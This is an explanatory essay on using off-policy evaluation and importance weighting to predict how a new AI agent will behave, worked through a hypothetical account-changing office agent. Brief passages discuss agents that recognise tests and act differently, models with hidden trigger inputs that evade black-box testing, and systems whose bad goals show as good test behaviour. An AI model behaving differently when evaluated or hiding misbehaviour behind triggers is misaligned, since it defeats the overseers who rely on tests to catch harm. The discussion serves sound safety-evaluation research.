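# Off-policy evaluation as a guide to predicting how an untested AI agent will behave

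## What off-policy evaluation does

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods that use records of what one decision-maker did to estimate how another would perform. A hospital may have years of records on patients whose doctors followed one dosing rule, and want to know how similar patients would fare under a different rule. A news site may have a log of the headlines its old software displayed and the clicks each one drew, and want to estimate the click rate of the replacement software. In both cases, nobody has used the new method yet, so all the evidence comes from the old one.

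The methods come from statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the consequences of its actions. They also matter for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files, answering customers or changing records. Like the hospital, the people who approve a new agent often have long logs from the agent already in service and little or no data from the new one.

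### Policies, trajectories and outcomes

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation, which most papers call the state, is the information the decision-maker has when choosing. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples; the corresponding actions are a motor command and a treatment. A policy may always select the same action in a given situation or leave part of the choice to chance.

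A trained AI agent has a policy even though nobody wrote down a rule for how it acts. Given the same request a thousand times, it will take one action in some runs and another in the rest. Its policy consists of the probabilities behind those frequencies, for every situation it might meet.

A trajectory is the record of one episode, with its situations, actions and outcomes in order. The horizon is the number of decisions in a trajectory. Choosing one headline for one visitor has a horizon of one. The horizon is well above one when a patient completes a multi-stage treatment or a user finishes a long conversation with a chatbot, two examples mentioned in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025).

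The outcome is what the evaluator counts. In reinforcement learning, it is a number called the reward, and a policy's value is the total reward it earns on average. The reward can also measure something bad. If it is 1 when an episode ends in some defined harm and 0 otherwise, the policy's value is its harm rate, the expected share of episodes that end in that harm.

Every off-policy problem involves two policies. The logging policy produced the recorded data, and the target policy is the one whose conduct or performance the evaluator wants to predict. (Many papers call the logging policy the "behavior policy", which is confusing when the behaviour in question is the target policy's.) *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) defines the task as estimating the value of a target policy using only historical data that another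 policy generated.

### Running the new policy, or reading the old records

The obvious alternative is to run the new policy and count the harmful outcomes. If a new agent handles 10,000 requests and 105 of them end in harm, its harm rate is about 1.05%, with a margin of error that a standard formula gives. Web companies routinely do this with A/B tests, also called bucket tests. They send a random share of live traffic to the new system and the rest to the old one, then compare the results. This method assumes little except that next month's traffic will resemble this month's.

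In medicine, a trial of an untested policy can harm patients. Steier points out that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes until an algorithm converges, and that nobody should use a policy learned from hospital records without a quantified assurance that it improves on current practice. A simulator would avoid the risk to patients, but Jiang and Xie note that an accurate one is hard to build when it must reproduce human biology or psychology. Policies for treating patients, teaching students or serving customers can therefore often be tried only on real people.

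Live tests of commercial systems have other drawbacks. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), researchers at Yahoo, listed several in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. Putting each candidate into the live system takes engineering work and risks annoying readers, and online measurements drift so much over time that a live comparison is hard to repeat. The payments company Adyen uses software to adjust the details of a transaction so that the customer's bank is more likely to authorise it. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, reports that 58% of the company's A/B tests were flat or inconclusive, and that these took up more than 20 weeks of experimentation a year. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, describe ad-ranking systems at Meta, where engineers have many more candidate models than they can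 test live. The engineers use estimates from logs to reject some bad models before any user meets them and to help decide which of the others to test live.

Testing an AI agent that has access to real accounts causes harm at the rate the test is meant to measure. The problem is worse for rare harms. If a harm occurs once in a thousand episodes, an evaluator needs about 10,000 episodes to see it ten times, and must accept those ten harms. Using old records requires no new episodes, and any harm in them has already happened.

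A log of decisions records only the outcomes of the actions that were taken, so where a new policy would have chosen differently, the outcome it would have produced is missing. This is the main difference from ordinary testing in machine learning. To test a program that recognises cats, a researcher counts its mistakes on pictures with known labels. The labels do not depend on the program's answers, so the same pictures can be used to score any number of programs. Li and colleagues' log showed whether a reader clicked on the article that the site displayed, but contained nothing about the articles it might have displayed instead. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, make the same observation about patients, whose records contain the result of the treatment they received but not the results of the alternatives.

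Showing that a model predicts the logged outcomes well doesn't help much either. Malmir and colleagues note that the standard accuracy scores measure how well a model predicts on logged data, but don't show what would follow from the different actions a new policy would take.

### Where the methods came from

The oldest ingredient is importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution, because it is convenient or the only one available, and weights each sample by how much more or less likely it is under the distribution of interest. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the idea in two reports of June 1949 by Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel, who were among a group of scientists studying how thick shields weaken neutron and gamma radiation. Kahn and his co-author T. E. Harris described forcing simulated neutrons into the regions that mattered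 most for the answer. The first reports called the technique "quota sampling", and the present name appeared in print in 1950. According to a footnote in a conference volume from that year, the statistician W. Edwards Deming remarked that survey samplers in the social sciences had known the method in various forms for many years.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, brought the technique to reinforcement learning. They described the problem as a mismatch of distributions, because the evaluator wants data from the target policy but has data from another. They then applied importance sampling to whole episodes, weighting each complete sequence of decisions. They were interested in learning rather than safety, and wanted a program to learn about many policies from a single stream of experience because it can follow only one policy at a time.

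About ten years later, large commercial logs became available for a simpler form of the problem, the contextual bandit, which has a horizon of one. A visitor with certain characteristics arrives, the system picks an article or an advertisement, and the visitor either clicks or doesn't. Li and colleagues used such a log to evaluate new algorithms with a method they called replay. The site had to choose among its articles at random for some of its traffic. The evaluator then kept only the logged visits on which the new algorithm would have picked the article the site displayed. The average over those visits estimates the new algorithm's click rate. With *K* articles to choose from, the method keeps about one visit in *K*, so a reliable estimate needs a large log. Replay works because the site chose at random, a condition few logs of AI agents would meet.

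### An office agent as a worked case

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to handle requests to change customer accounts. For each request, the agent either makes the change immediately or asks the customer to confirm first. The old agent, which is now in service, acts without asking in 10% of requests and asks first in 90%. The company is considering a new agent that would act without asking in 50%. Harm, such as a wrong change that costs the customer money, follows 2% of changes made without asking and 0.1% of confirmed ones.

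The old agent is the logging policy and the new agent is the target policy. Each request is a trajectory with a horizon of one. Both true harm rates follow by multiplication:

- old agent: 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.20% + 0.09% = **0.29%**
- new agent: 0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 0.1% = 1.00% + 0.05% = **1.05%**

The same figures as expected counts:

| Per 100,000 requests | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
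| Changes without asking | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Harms that follow them | 200 | 1,000 |
| Changes after asking | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Harms that follow them | 90 | 50 |
| All harms | 290 | 1,050 |

The evaluator sees only the old agent's column, which is a log with one line per request. Each line records the request, what the agent did, and whether harm followed. The evaluator has to predict the new agent's column.

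The simplest method is to average the outcomes in the log, which gives 290 harms in 100,000 requests, or 0.29%. This is a good estimate of the old agent's harm rate, but it is too low for the new agent by a factor of about 3.6. The cause, according to Dudík and colleagues, is that past data typically misrepresent the proportions of actions a new policy would take. In this log, nine in ten entries record the safer action, which the new agent would take only half the time.

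A longer log does not correct this error. The usual 95% margin around the raw average is about 0.03 percentage points at 100,000 requests and about 0.003 at ten million, but the average converges on 0.29%, while the new agent's true rate is 1.05%. A narrow margin of error is therefore no evidence that this kind of forecast is right. The raw average can also be too high. If a new agent always asked first and had a true rate of 0.1%, the same average would be nearly three times the true rate.

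The log can still be used to estimate the new agent's harm rate. It records 200 harms in 10,000 unasked changes (2%) and 90 in 90,000 confirmed ones (0.1%), and the evaluator can reweight these rates by how often the new agent would take each action. This relies on an assumption that Malmir and colleagues state for advertisements, that the same action in the same situation leads to the same distribution of outcomes, whichever policy chose it. The assumption holds in the office example because all the requests are alike by construction, but real requests differ. If the old agent had made only trivial changes without asking, such as correcting the spelling of a street name, while the new agent would also close accounts without asking, the 2% in the log would be a poor guide to the harm rate of the new agent's unasked changes.

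Three families of methods correct for the wrong mixture. Reweighting methods average the recorded outcomes, weighting each record by how much more or less likely the new agent was than the old one to take the recorded action. Modelling methods use the log to fit a predictor of the outcome from the situation and the action, then average its predictions over the actions the new agent would take. Combined methods, which statisticians call doubly robust, start with such a predictor and use the reweighted records to correct its errors. On a log as large and tidy as this one, all three would give estimates close to 1.05%. Their estimates differ more when records are few, situations vary or horizons are long. According to Dudík and colleagues, outcome models usually tend to have large bias, or systematic error, while reweighting tends to have large variance, so its estimates change a lot from sample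 to sample.

### Coverage

All three families need coverage (also called overlap or support), the degree to which the data contain the situations and actions on which the prediction depends. The office case is tractable because the old agent acted without asking in one request out of ten, which leaves 10,000 examples of the action that matters most. If it had done so once in 10,000 requests, the log would hold about ten examples, and the chance that none of them ended in harm would be about 82%, so an evaluator could easily conclude that unasked changes are safe. If it had always asked, the log would look the same whether unasked changes did harm in 2% of cases or in 40%, and a larger log from the same agent would not help distinguish the two. Precup and colleagues therefore required the logging policy to give every action some chance in every situation. Jiang and Xie require this only for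 actions the target policy might take. Companies sometimes collect data for coverage in advance. Egg's estimates at Adyen, for example, draw on the slice of traffic in which the system explores at random. The equivalent for an office agent would be to deliberately let the old agent make account changes without asking on a random selection of requests, which would expose customers to any resulting harm.

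## Stating what is to be predicted about the agent

The forecast of 1.05% for the new office agent assumes that customers will keep sending the same sorts of request and that changes made without asking will keep going wrong about as often as before. If either assumption fails, the harm rate will change even if the agent does not. Kaur (2026) likewise argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the harm rate observed in a safety test depends on the model, on how the evaluator sampled and posed the requests, and on what the scoring rule counts as harm.

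For a task with one decision, the dependence fits on a line:

harm rate = sum over all situations *s* and actions *a* of *d*(*s*) × *π*(*a* | *s*) × *h*(*s*, *a*)

Here *d*(*s*) is the share of requests in which situation *s* arises, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in that situation, and *h*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that harm follows. Tasks with several decisions also need a rule for how each action leads to the next situation. A prediction about untested behavior is well posed only once the evaluator has said which of these quantities differ between the data and the case being predicted.

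### Four kinds of mismatch

| What differs from the data | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A new model faces the old model's traffic | Past requests; the old agent's actions and their outcomes; what the new agent does with the same requests | Outcomes of actions the old agent rarely or never took |
| The same model faces new situations | The agent's conduct and its outcomes on past requests | The future mix of requests; conduct and outcomes on kinds absent from the log |
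| The model gets new tools or longer tasks | Conduct with the old tools on short tasks | How the agent uses the new tools, where long tasks lead, and how the world answers |
| The claim covers every situation ("it has goal G") | Conduct in the sampled situations | Conduct in all the others, including those nobody has thought of |

**A new model on old traffic.** This is the textbook case, in which only *π* changes. The new office agent more often acts without asking than the old one did, while the customers and the consequences of each action stay the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied almost exactly this case at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had unreleased models write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations.

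**The same model in new situations.** Suppose the company adopts the new agent and measures a harm rate of 1.05%. Personal customers send 95% of the requests, with a harm rate of 0.9%, and business customers send the other 5%, with a harm rate of 3.9%. If business customers send 40% next year, the overall rate will double to 0.60 × 0.9% + 0.40 × 3.9% = 2.10%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the mix of situations changes but what follows from each action in each situation stays the same.

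Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* that standard off-policy methods assume the mix of situations stays the same. Their estimators allow both the policy and the mix to change, by also weighting each record by how much more or less common its situation will be. In the office log, this extra weight would be 8 for each business request (40% divided by 5%) and about 0.63 for each personal one. But the evaluator needs a sample of the new situations to work out these weights, and a company forecasting next year's customers has none. If the log contained no business requests, there would also be no records of them to weight.

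The assumption of covariate shift can also fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, notes that the right answer for a given input may change even if the distribution of inputs stays the same. Fraudsters might learn to send requests that look just like ordinary address changes. The log would then contain many similar requests, but their recorded outcomes would be out of date.

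**New tools or longer tasks.** If the company gives the agent a new tool for issuing refunds, the log contains no refunds by anyone, so old records can't be used to predict how the agent will use the tool or how much money will be lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a policy can change the situations it encounters even when the rules of its environment stay the same. For example, an agent that grants refunds readily will soon get more requests for them.

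Longer tasks are a problem even without new tools. If an agent makes 50 account changes in one task, and each carries an independent 1.05% chance of harm, about 41% of tasks will cause at least one harm. Independence is a guess, though, since a mistake in step 3 may cause ten more, or the agent may notice it and become careful. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across successive ChatGPT models are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in a model's abilities.

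A certifier might want to write that the agent has the goal of protecting customers' money. This reads naturally as a claim about a disposition, like the claim that a glass is fragile. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), something can have a disposition without ever showing the characteristic behaviour, and philosophers often understand dispositions through conditionals, such as "if someone dropped the glass, it would break". On this reading, "it has goal G" is a large set of conditionals about what the agent would do in circumstances that mostly never arise. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers philosophers who hold that beliefs and desires consist of such dispositions, and concludes that they would have to check an agent's total set of dispositions before attributing beliefs or desires to it.

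An agent's observed behavior usually fits more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing program that trained on levels where a coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the same behavior throughout training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the program still avoided obstacles competently but could run to the wrong place. The range of possible goals is wider for language models because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes, researchers have little idea what drives, if any, to attribute to them.

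The same paper notes that many attributions of beliefs and goals may give identical predictions in the situations people care about. Once a certifier has said which situations matter, they can leave open the choice between goals that predict the same conduct there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement over whether people can identify the conditions that trigger a disposition and the behaviour that manifests it, even for simple properties such as solubility. A certifier who attributes a goal to an agent should at least try to name both.

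### Where the agent case departs from the textbook

In the standard problem, the target policy is a known function, so the evaluator can compute the probability of any action in any situation. To simplify the presentation, Jiang and Xie also assume that the distribution of starting situations is known. The evaluator then needs the log only to learn how the world responds to the actions.

For an agent, the known and unknown parts are arranged differently:

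| Quantity | Textbook problem | Certifying an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which situations arise | Same as in the log, or known | Depends on future users, and partly on the agent's own replies |
| What the policy does in each | Computable | The certifier can estimate it by running the agent |
| How the world responds | Unknown, but logged for the actions taken | Unknown; evidence comes from old logs, stand-ins or limited trials |

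A certifier with access to an agent can send it the same request 1,000 times and estimate how often it acts without asking, to within about three percentage points. Last year's doctors can't be tested this way. But the agent's runs don't show how often customers will send that request, or how much a wrong change would harm them. If the test environment returns invented replies to the agent's actions, the result also depends on how realistic those replies are.

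The distribution of situations is also hard to establish. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs to a chatbot doesn't show that future conversations will follow it. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the interface, and the model's last response. The paper allows that a bounded workflow may support a defensible distribution, and calls for regulators to require explicit boundaries covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. An office agent that only handles address changes from one web form might meet that standard, but a general assistant with a browser probably wouldn't.

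Being able to run the agent also helps only if it follows the same policy in tests as in real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) calls this a stationarity assumption, and an agent that recognises tests can violate it.

### The argument about certificates

These differences lead to a short argument about what a certificate of an agent's dispositions can be worth:

1. To certify a disposition is to make a claim about situations that nobody has sampled.
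2. Such a claim is an inference from one distribution of situations to another.
3. An inference of this kind needs either coverage or an assumption that carries over from the sampled situations to the rest.
4. So the certificate is worth no more than its coverage and its assumptions.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, since a document that described only the tested situations would be a test report. It has an exception for systems with few possible inputs. An engineer can test all 500 settings of a simple controller and certify each one from direct observation. An agent that reads free text has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all.

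Premise 2 includes the mild case in which the two distributions are the same and the test differs from real use only by sampling error. One check on whether safety tests meet this condition is Kaur's comparison of the prompts in two widely used benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Kaur cautions that the real queries came from ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attacks and so might resemble real attack traffic quite well. There is no large public collection of such traffic to check against.

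The argument depends most on premise 3, which Kaur supports with a simple construction. Suppose all the harm occurs in one region of situations, which the test almost never enters and real use almost always does. The agent can then pass every test and still cause harm nearly every day. So a clean result bounds the harm rate on the test distribution but puts no upper limit on the rate in use, unless something links the two. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) contains a parallel result for classifiers, which is that any label for an example outside the training distribution is compatible with the assumptions.

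It is also not enough for the new situations to resemble the old ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews theorems about a learner that has labelled examples from only one setting. Even if the correct labelling rule is the same in both settings and the two sets of inputs are close by a standard measure, the learner can, with high probability, be wrong more than half the time. The theorems show that this can happen in badly chosen cases, not that it usually does. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that different hypotheses about an agent can agree on every tested history and diverge elsewhere, but it assumes a set of hypotheses rich enough for this, so the conclusion can be avoided by justifying a narrower set.

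One way to narrow it is to assume that something carries over from one setting to the other. Mukundan and colleagues draw on work by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim on transporting the results of an experiment to another setting. The investigator has to state how the two settings differ and which causal relationships stay the same. In the office case, the certifier might assume that the agent decides whether to ask based on the size of the sum involved, whoever the customer is. The certifier could then learn a good deal from tests on personal customers about how the agent behaves with business customers who have similar sums at stake. The assumption may be false, but it is specific enough to test by changing the customer and keeping the sum fixed.

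Despite the conclusion in step 4, a certificate that rests on good coverage and a well-tested assumption may deserve a lot of trust. But its stated confidence level usually accounts only for sampling error, and a larger sample won't reduce the risk that the assumption is false. Suppose a bound holds with 95% probability if some assumption is true, and a reader thinks the assumption has an 80% chance of being true. The reader can then count on the bound with a probability of only 76% (0.8 × 0.95), unless there is reason to think it would hold even if the assumption were false.

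### Querying the model at will

One objection is that a certifier need not be limited to the coverage of data someone else collected, because it can send an agent any request it likes, whereas a hospital can't go back and give last year's patients a different drug. Theory gives this some support. Steier's survey treats a learner who can query any situation and action on demand much like one who explores freely and so isn't limited by coverage.

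Skilled querying can also provide far more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, supposing that a team of attackers would get a harmful output from an unsafe model nine times in ten, but from an acceptable one only one time in ten. If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If a fixed benchmark were used to distinguish a harm rate of one in a thousand from half that rate, it would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful output, to shift the odds as much.

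But running the agent reveals *π* only at the inputs the certifier thought to try, and there are too many inputs to try them all. It also adds nothing to what the certifier knows about *d* and *h*. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that misbehave only on a small set of trigger inputs. If a randomly drawn test input has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a trigger, random testing takes 1,000 queries on average to find one, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

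Choosing queries cleverly may not help the evaluator. Srivastava scatters the triggers as if at random, so every query has the same chance *ε* of hitting one. After *m* queries, the worst-case expected error is at least (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), where *L* is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs. With *ε* = 0.001, *L* = 1 and 100 queries, this bound is 0.0225 percentage points.

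This number is small because the triggers in that construction are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, which favours the objection. To prove that harm can be everywhere in use and still invisible to an evaluator who chooses the queries, Srivastava has to assume that whoever supplies the real inputs holds a secret key that the evaluator lacks. Real failures probably cluster around particular topics and phrasings, which would help a good tester find them. Srivastava leaves open how much an intelligent search gains in such cases. Choosing queries freely is thus a real advantage over the textbook evaluator, but the certifier still has to explain why the chosen inputs represent the ones that will arise.

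### Regularity in trained policies

Kaur's construction puts all the harm in situations the tests don't cover, but trained policies seldom seem to fail so selectively. An agent that asked before closing each of 5,000 accounts will very probably ask before closing the next one, even though it has never seen that customer's name. The objection is that if policies generalise in regular ways, a certifier can infer a great deal about untested situations.

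There is evidence for such regularity. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024, and had three newer models each answer the last message. From the answers they estimated how often each model would misbehave in real use. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent traffic. Using the old conversations, they also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The old conversations were therefore informative, but less so than recent ones. These results cover only chat with one company's models.

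The evidence for agents is more mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues of agents on six benchmarks. The correlation between the rankings on any two benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. How well an agent's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another therefore depends heavily on which two are compared.

The program that headed for the wrong place in its game is also a warning, but *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that such results came from test data very unlike the training data, and that in realistic settings a system with the wrong goal is often incompetent too. It gives the example of a system that learned to call a skin tumour malignant when a ruler appeared in the photograph. That system would diagnose badly on more varied photographs, so it would be unlikely to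 reach patients.

This is a fair point about failures that show up as poor performance before release, but it is weaker when the wrong goal leads to good conduct in tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success at tasks becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with a bad objective may find good behaviour useful. The same paper calls the current evidence of deliberate scheming limited and often anecdotal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) argues more generally that several goals may be consistent with a model's behaviour in a given setting.

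Someone who appeals to regularity has accepted premise 3 and chosen its second option, an assumption that carries over. That is fine if the certifier names the regularity in the certificate. The certifier can then test it, for example by predicting how the agent behaves with business customers from how it behaves with personal ones and comparing the prediction with actual runs.

### Averages and worst cases

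"Harm follows at most 1% of requests" is a claim about an average over some distribution, while "It never closes an account without asking" mentions no distribution. Premise 2 might therefore seem to misdescribe dispositions by treating them as claims about a second distribution rather than about every case.

The two kinds of claim differ, and confusing them can do harm. A harm rate of 0.1% could mean that every customer faces a one-in-a-thousand risk, or that one customer in a thousand, who phrases requests in an unusual way, is harmed every time. Srivastava gives a similar example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. Its average record may be excellent, but a buyer in a snowy region will drive in snow on nearly every trip.

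A worst-case claim needs more support than an average-case one. A distribution can consist entirely of the worst situation, so a bound on the worst case is a bound on the average under every possible distribution. The certifier therefore needs coverage of every situation, or an assumption that applies to all of them. The objection is right that premise 2 understates the gap for such claims, but correcting the premise strengthens the conclusion.

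Developers of certification methods mostly settle for guarantees about average behaviour. *Lumos* (2025) is a programming language for specifying a distribution of prompts, drawing independent samples from it, and statistically certifying a system's behaviour over that distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers formal bounds on the probability of harmful outputs, and states that alignment training cannot guarantee their absence. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a method for steering a model's internal states away from unsafe regions, disclaims a worst-case guarantee because the safety data are finite while the space of possible outputs is enormous, and because an internal state that the method classifies as safe can still lead to unsafe text.

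Worst-case claims are easier to support when they concern what the agent can do. If the company's database rejects any account closure that lacks the customer's confirmation, no request can produce an unconfirmed closure, whatever the model outputs. An engineer can check this by inspecting the database and its permissions. The guarantee is about the database, so it would hold equally well for an agent with a different goal.

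## Reweighting logged behaviour to predict a different agent

The old office agent changes accounts without asking in one request out of ten, and the new agent would do so in one out of two. To predict the new agent's harm rate from the old agent's log, the evaluator should therefore count each unasked change five times and each confirmed change a little over half a time. These multipliers are importance weights:

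importance weight = *π*(*a* | *s*) / *μ*(*a* | *s*)

Here *π* is the target policy, as before, and *μ* is the logging policy. The weight is 0.50 / 0.10 = 5 for an unasked change and 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.556 for a confirmed one. The evaluator multiplies each recorded outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm) by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of records:

(200 × 5 + 90 × 0.556) / 100,000 = 1,050 / 100,000 = **1.05%**

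This is the new agent's true harm rate, and every record behind it comes from the old agent.

### Why the weights work

Consider a single situation *s*. The old agent takes action *a* there with probability *μ*(*a* | *s*), and harm follows with probability *h*(*s*, *a*). On average, the action's contribution to the weighted total is

*μ*(*a* | *s*) × [*π*(*a* | *s*) / *μ*(*a* | *s*)] × *h*(*s*, *a*) = *π*(*a* | *s*) × *h*(*s*, *a*)

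The logging probability cancels, leaving what the action would contribute if the new agent were choosing. Adding up these contributions over all actions and averaging over situations gives the new agent's harm rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical logs equals the true rate. The estimate from any single log can still be off by chance. With 100,000 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.06 if the company had run the new agent on that many requests and counted the harms.

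The cancellation is impossible where *μ* is zero, so reweighting needs coverage of every action the new agent might take. If the old agent had always asked, the log would contain 100,000 confirmed changes and about 100 harms, each with a weight of 0.5. The calculation would run without an error, but the estimate would be 0.05%, about a twentieth of the true rate. The one sign of the problem would be that the weights average 0.5, instead of about 1 as they do with full coverage, because half of the new agent's actions are missing from the log.

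The log must also record everything relevant to the outcome that influenced the old decisions. In medicine, this means the data must capture all the information clinicians use to choose a treatment (Taufiq, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*). A software agent's log can meet this condition by recording the agent's complete input.

### From one decision to several

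Suppose each task now involves several account changes. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the world's probabilities for its responses. The world responds in the same way whichever agent is acting, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two agents' trajectory probabilities, leaving the product of the single-decision weights. A task with two unasked changes and one confirmed change has a weight of 5 × 5 × 0.556, or about 13.9.

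*Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) gives two estimators that use these products. The trajectory-level estimator multiplies an episode's total outcome by the product of all its weights. The per-decision estimator multiplies the outcome of each step by the product of the weights up to that step. It can omit the later weights because they average 1 and because the agent's choice at step 4 cannot affect whether step 2 caused harm. Both estimators are unbiased, but the per-decision one has a smaller variance, as Liu, Tang and colleagues note in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). If the log records harm only at the end of each episode, however, the two estimators give the same result. The company would therefore get a lower-variance estimate by recording the step at which each harm happened and using the per-decision estimator.

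Either estimator can also be self-normalised, which means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. For example, an evaluator might have only 10,000 single-change requests and want to estimate the share that end without harm, when the true share for the new agent is 98.95%. The ordinary estimate has a margin of about 2.6 percentage points and would exceed 100% in about one log out of five, because the number of heavily weighted records varies by chance. Self-normalising reduces the margin to about 0.4 points and keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. It also introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. It barely changes the margin on the harm rate, because harms are rare.

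Self-normalising also hides the symptom of missing coverage, because it forces the weights to average 1. If the logged agent always asked, the estimate would be 0.1%, with no sign that half of the new agent's actions were missing from the log.

Some evaluators cap large weights to reduce variance further, but Taufiq notes that this introduces bias. If the outcome is a harm, capping can only lower the ordinary estimate, so the bias is towards underestimating the harm. In the office example, a cap of 3 would lower the estimate from 1.05% to 0.65%.

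### How the horizon uses up the log

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. The usual formula divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. For a large log, this is close to the number of records divided by the mean squared weight. In the office example, the mean squared weight is 0.10 × 5² + 0.90 × 0.556² = 2.78, so 100,000 logged requests give about the same precision as 36,000 equally weighted ones.

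The formula doesn't include outcomes, so it is only a guide. Most harms in the office log come from unrequested changes, which have the larger weight, so for estimating the harm rate the log is only as informative as about 21,000 direct runs of the new agent.

If a task has several decisions like this one, the mean squared weight is multiplied by 2.78 for each of them:

| Decisions per task | Mean squared weight | What 100,000 logged tasks are worth |
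|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | about 36,000 |
| 2 | 7.72 | about 13,000 |
| 5 | 165 | about 600 |
| 10 | 27,400 | about 4 |

With ten decisions per task, the new agent would make eight or more unasked changes in about 5.5% of tasks. The old agent does so in about four tasks in ten million, so a log of 100,000 tasks very probably contains no such task.

An evaluator may not be able to tell from the log how bad the problem is. The effective sample size calculated from the recorded weights at ten decisions would typically be in the tens or low hundreds, not 4, because the tasks with the most extreme weights, which account for most of the mean square, haven't happened yet.

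Liu and colleagues call this growth in variance the curse of horizon. They add that self-normalising often reduces the variance but can't in general prevent it from growing exponentially. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, explain the growth in a simple case. The logarithm of a trajectory's weight is a sum with one term per decision. Over many decisions, this sum roughly follows a bell curve whose variance is proportional to the horizon. The weight is the exponential of the sum, so its variance grows exponentially with the horizon.

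The growth is slow if the two agents behave almost alike. If the new agent acted without asking in 12% of requests instead of 50%, and each task involved a hundred decisions, a log of 100,000 tasks would still be worth about 64,000. Reweighting therefore works better for a company that updates its agent in small steps than for one that replaces it with a very different model.

### Counting visits instead of whole trajectories

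Jiang and Xie give an example in which the trajectory weights waste nearly all the data. There is one situation with two possible actions. The logging policy picks each action half the time, and the target policy always picks the same one. Only about one in a million logged trajectories of 20 steps matches the target policy at every step, and all the others get a weight of zero, even though half of the logged decisions match the target policy's choice.

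The remedy is to weight individual steps by occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each situation and action. The weight becomes

[*d*<sub>*π*</sub>(*s*) / *d*<sub>*μ*</sub>(*s*)] × [*π*(*a* | *s*) / *μ*(*a* | *s*)]

where *d*<sub>*π*</sub>(*s*) and *d*<sub>*μ*</sub>(*s*) are the shares of steps that the target and logging policies spend in situation *s*. This weight has two factors however long the episode is.

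Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with situations arranged in a circle. The logging policy usually steps clockwise, and the target policy steps anticlockwise with the same probability. Their long trajectories differ greatly, so the trajectory weights vary wildly. But by symmetry both policies spend the same share of time at each point on the circle. The first factor is therefore 1 everywhere, and each step needs only its single-decision weight.

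Something similar happens with the office agent if no change in a task affects later changes. The evaluator can then treat 100,000 ten-change tasks as a million separate changes, each with a weight of either 5 or 0.556. These are worth about 360,000 equally weighted changes, whereas the same log weighted by trajectory was worth about four tasks.

An agent's actions usually affect the situations it meets later, so the evaluator has to estimate the first factor from the log. Liu and colleagues use the fact that, over a long run, the share of a policy's steps that end in a given situation equals the share that start from it. They look for situation weights that make this true of every situation in the reweighted log. Xie and colleagues instead work forward through the episode, beginning with the mix of starting situations, which is the same for both policies. From the logged transitions and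 the single-decision weights, the evaluator estimates which situations the target policy would reach at step 2, then uses that estimate for step 3, and so on to the end.

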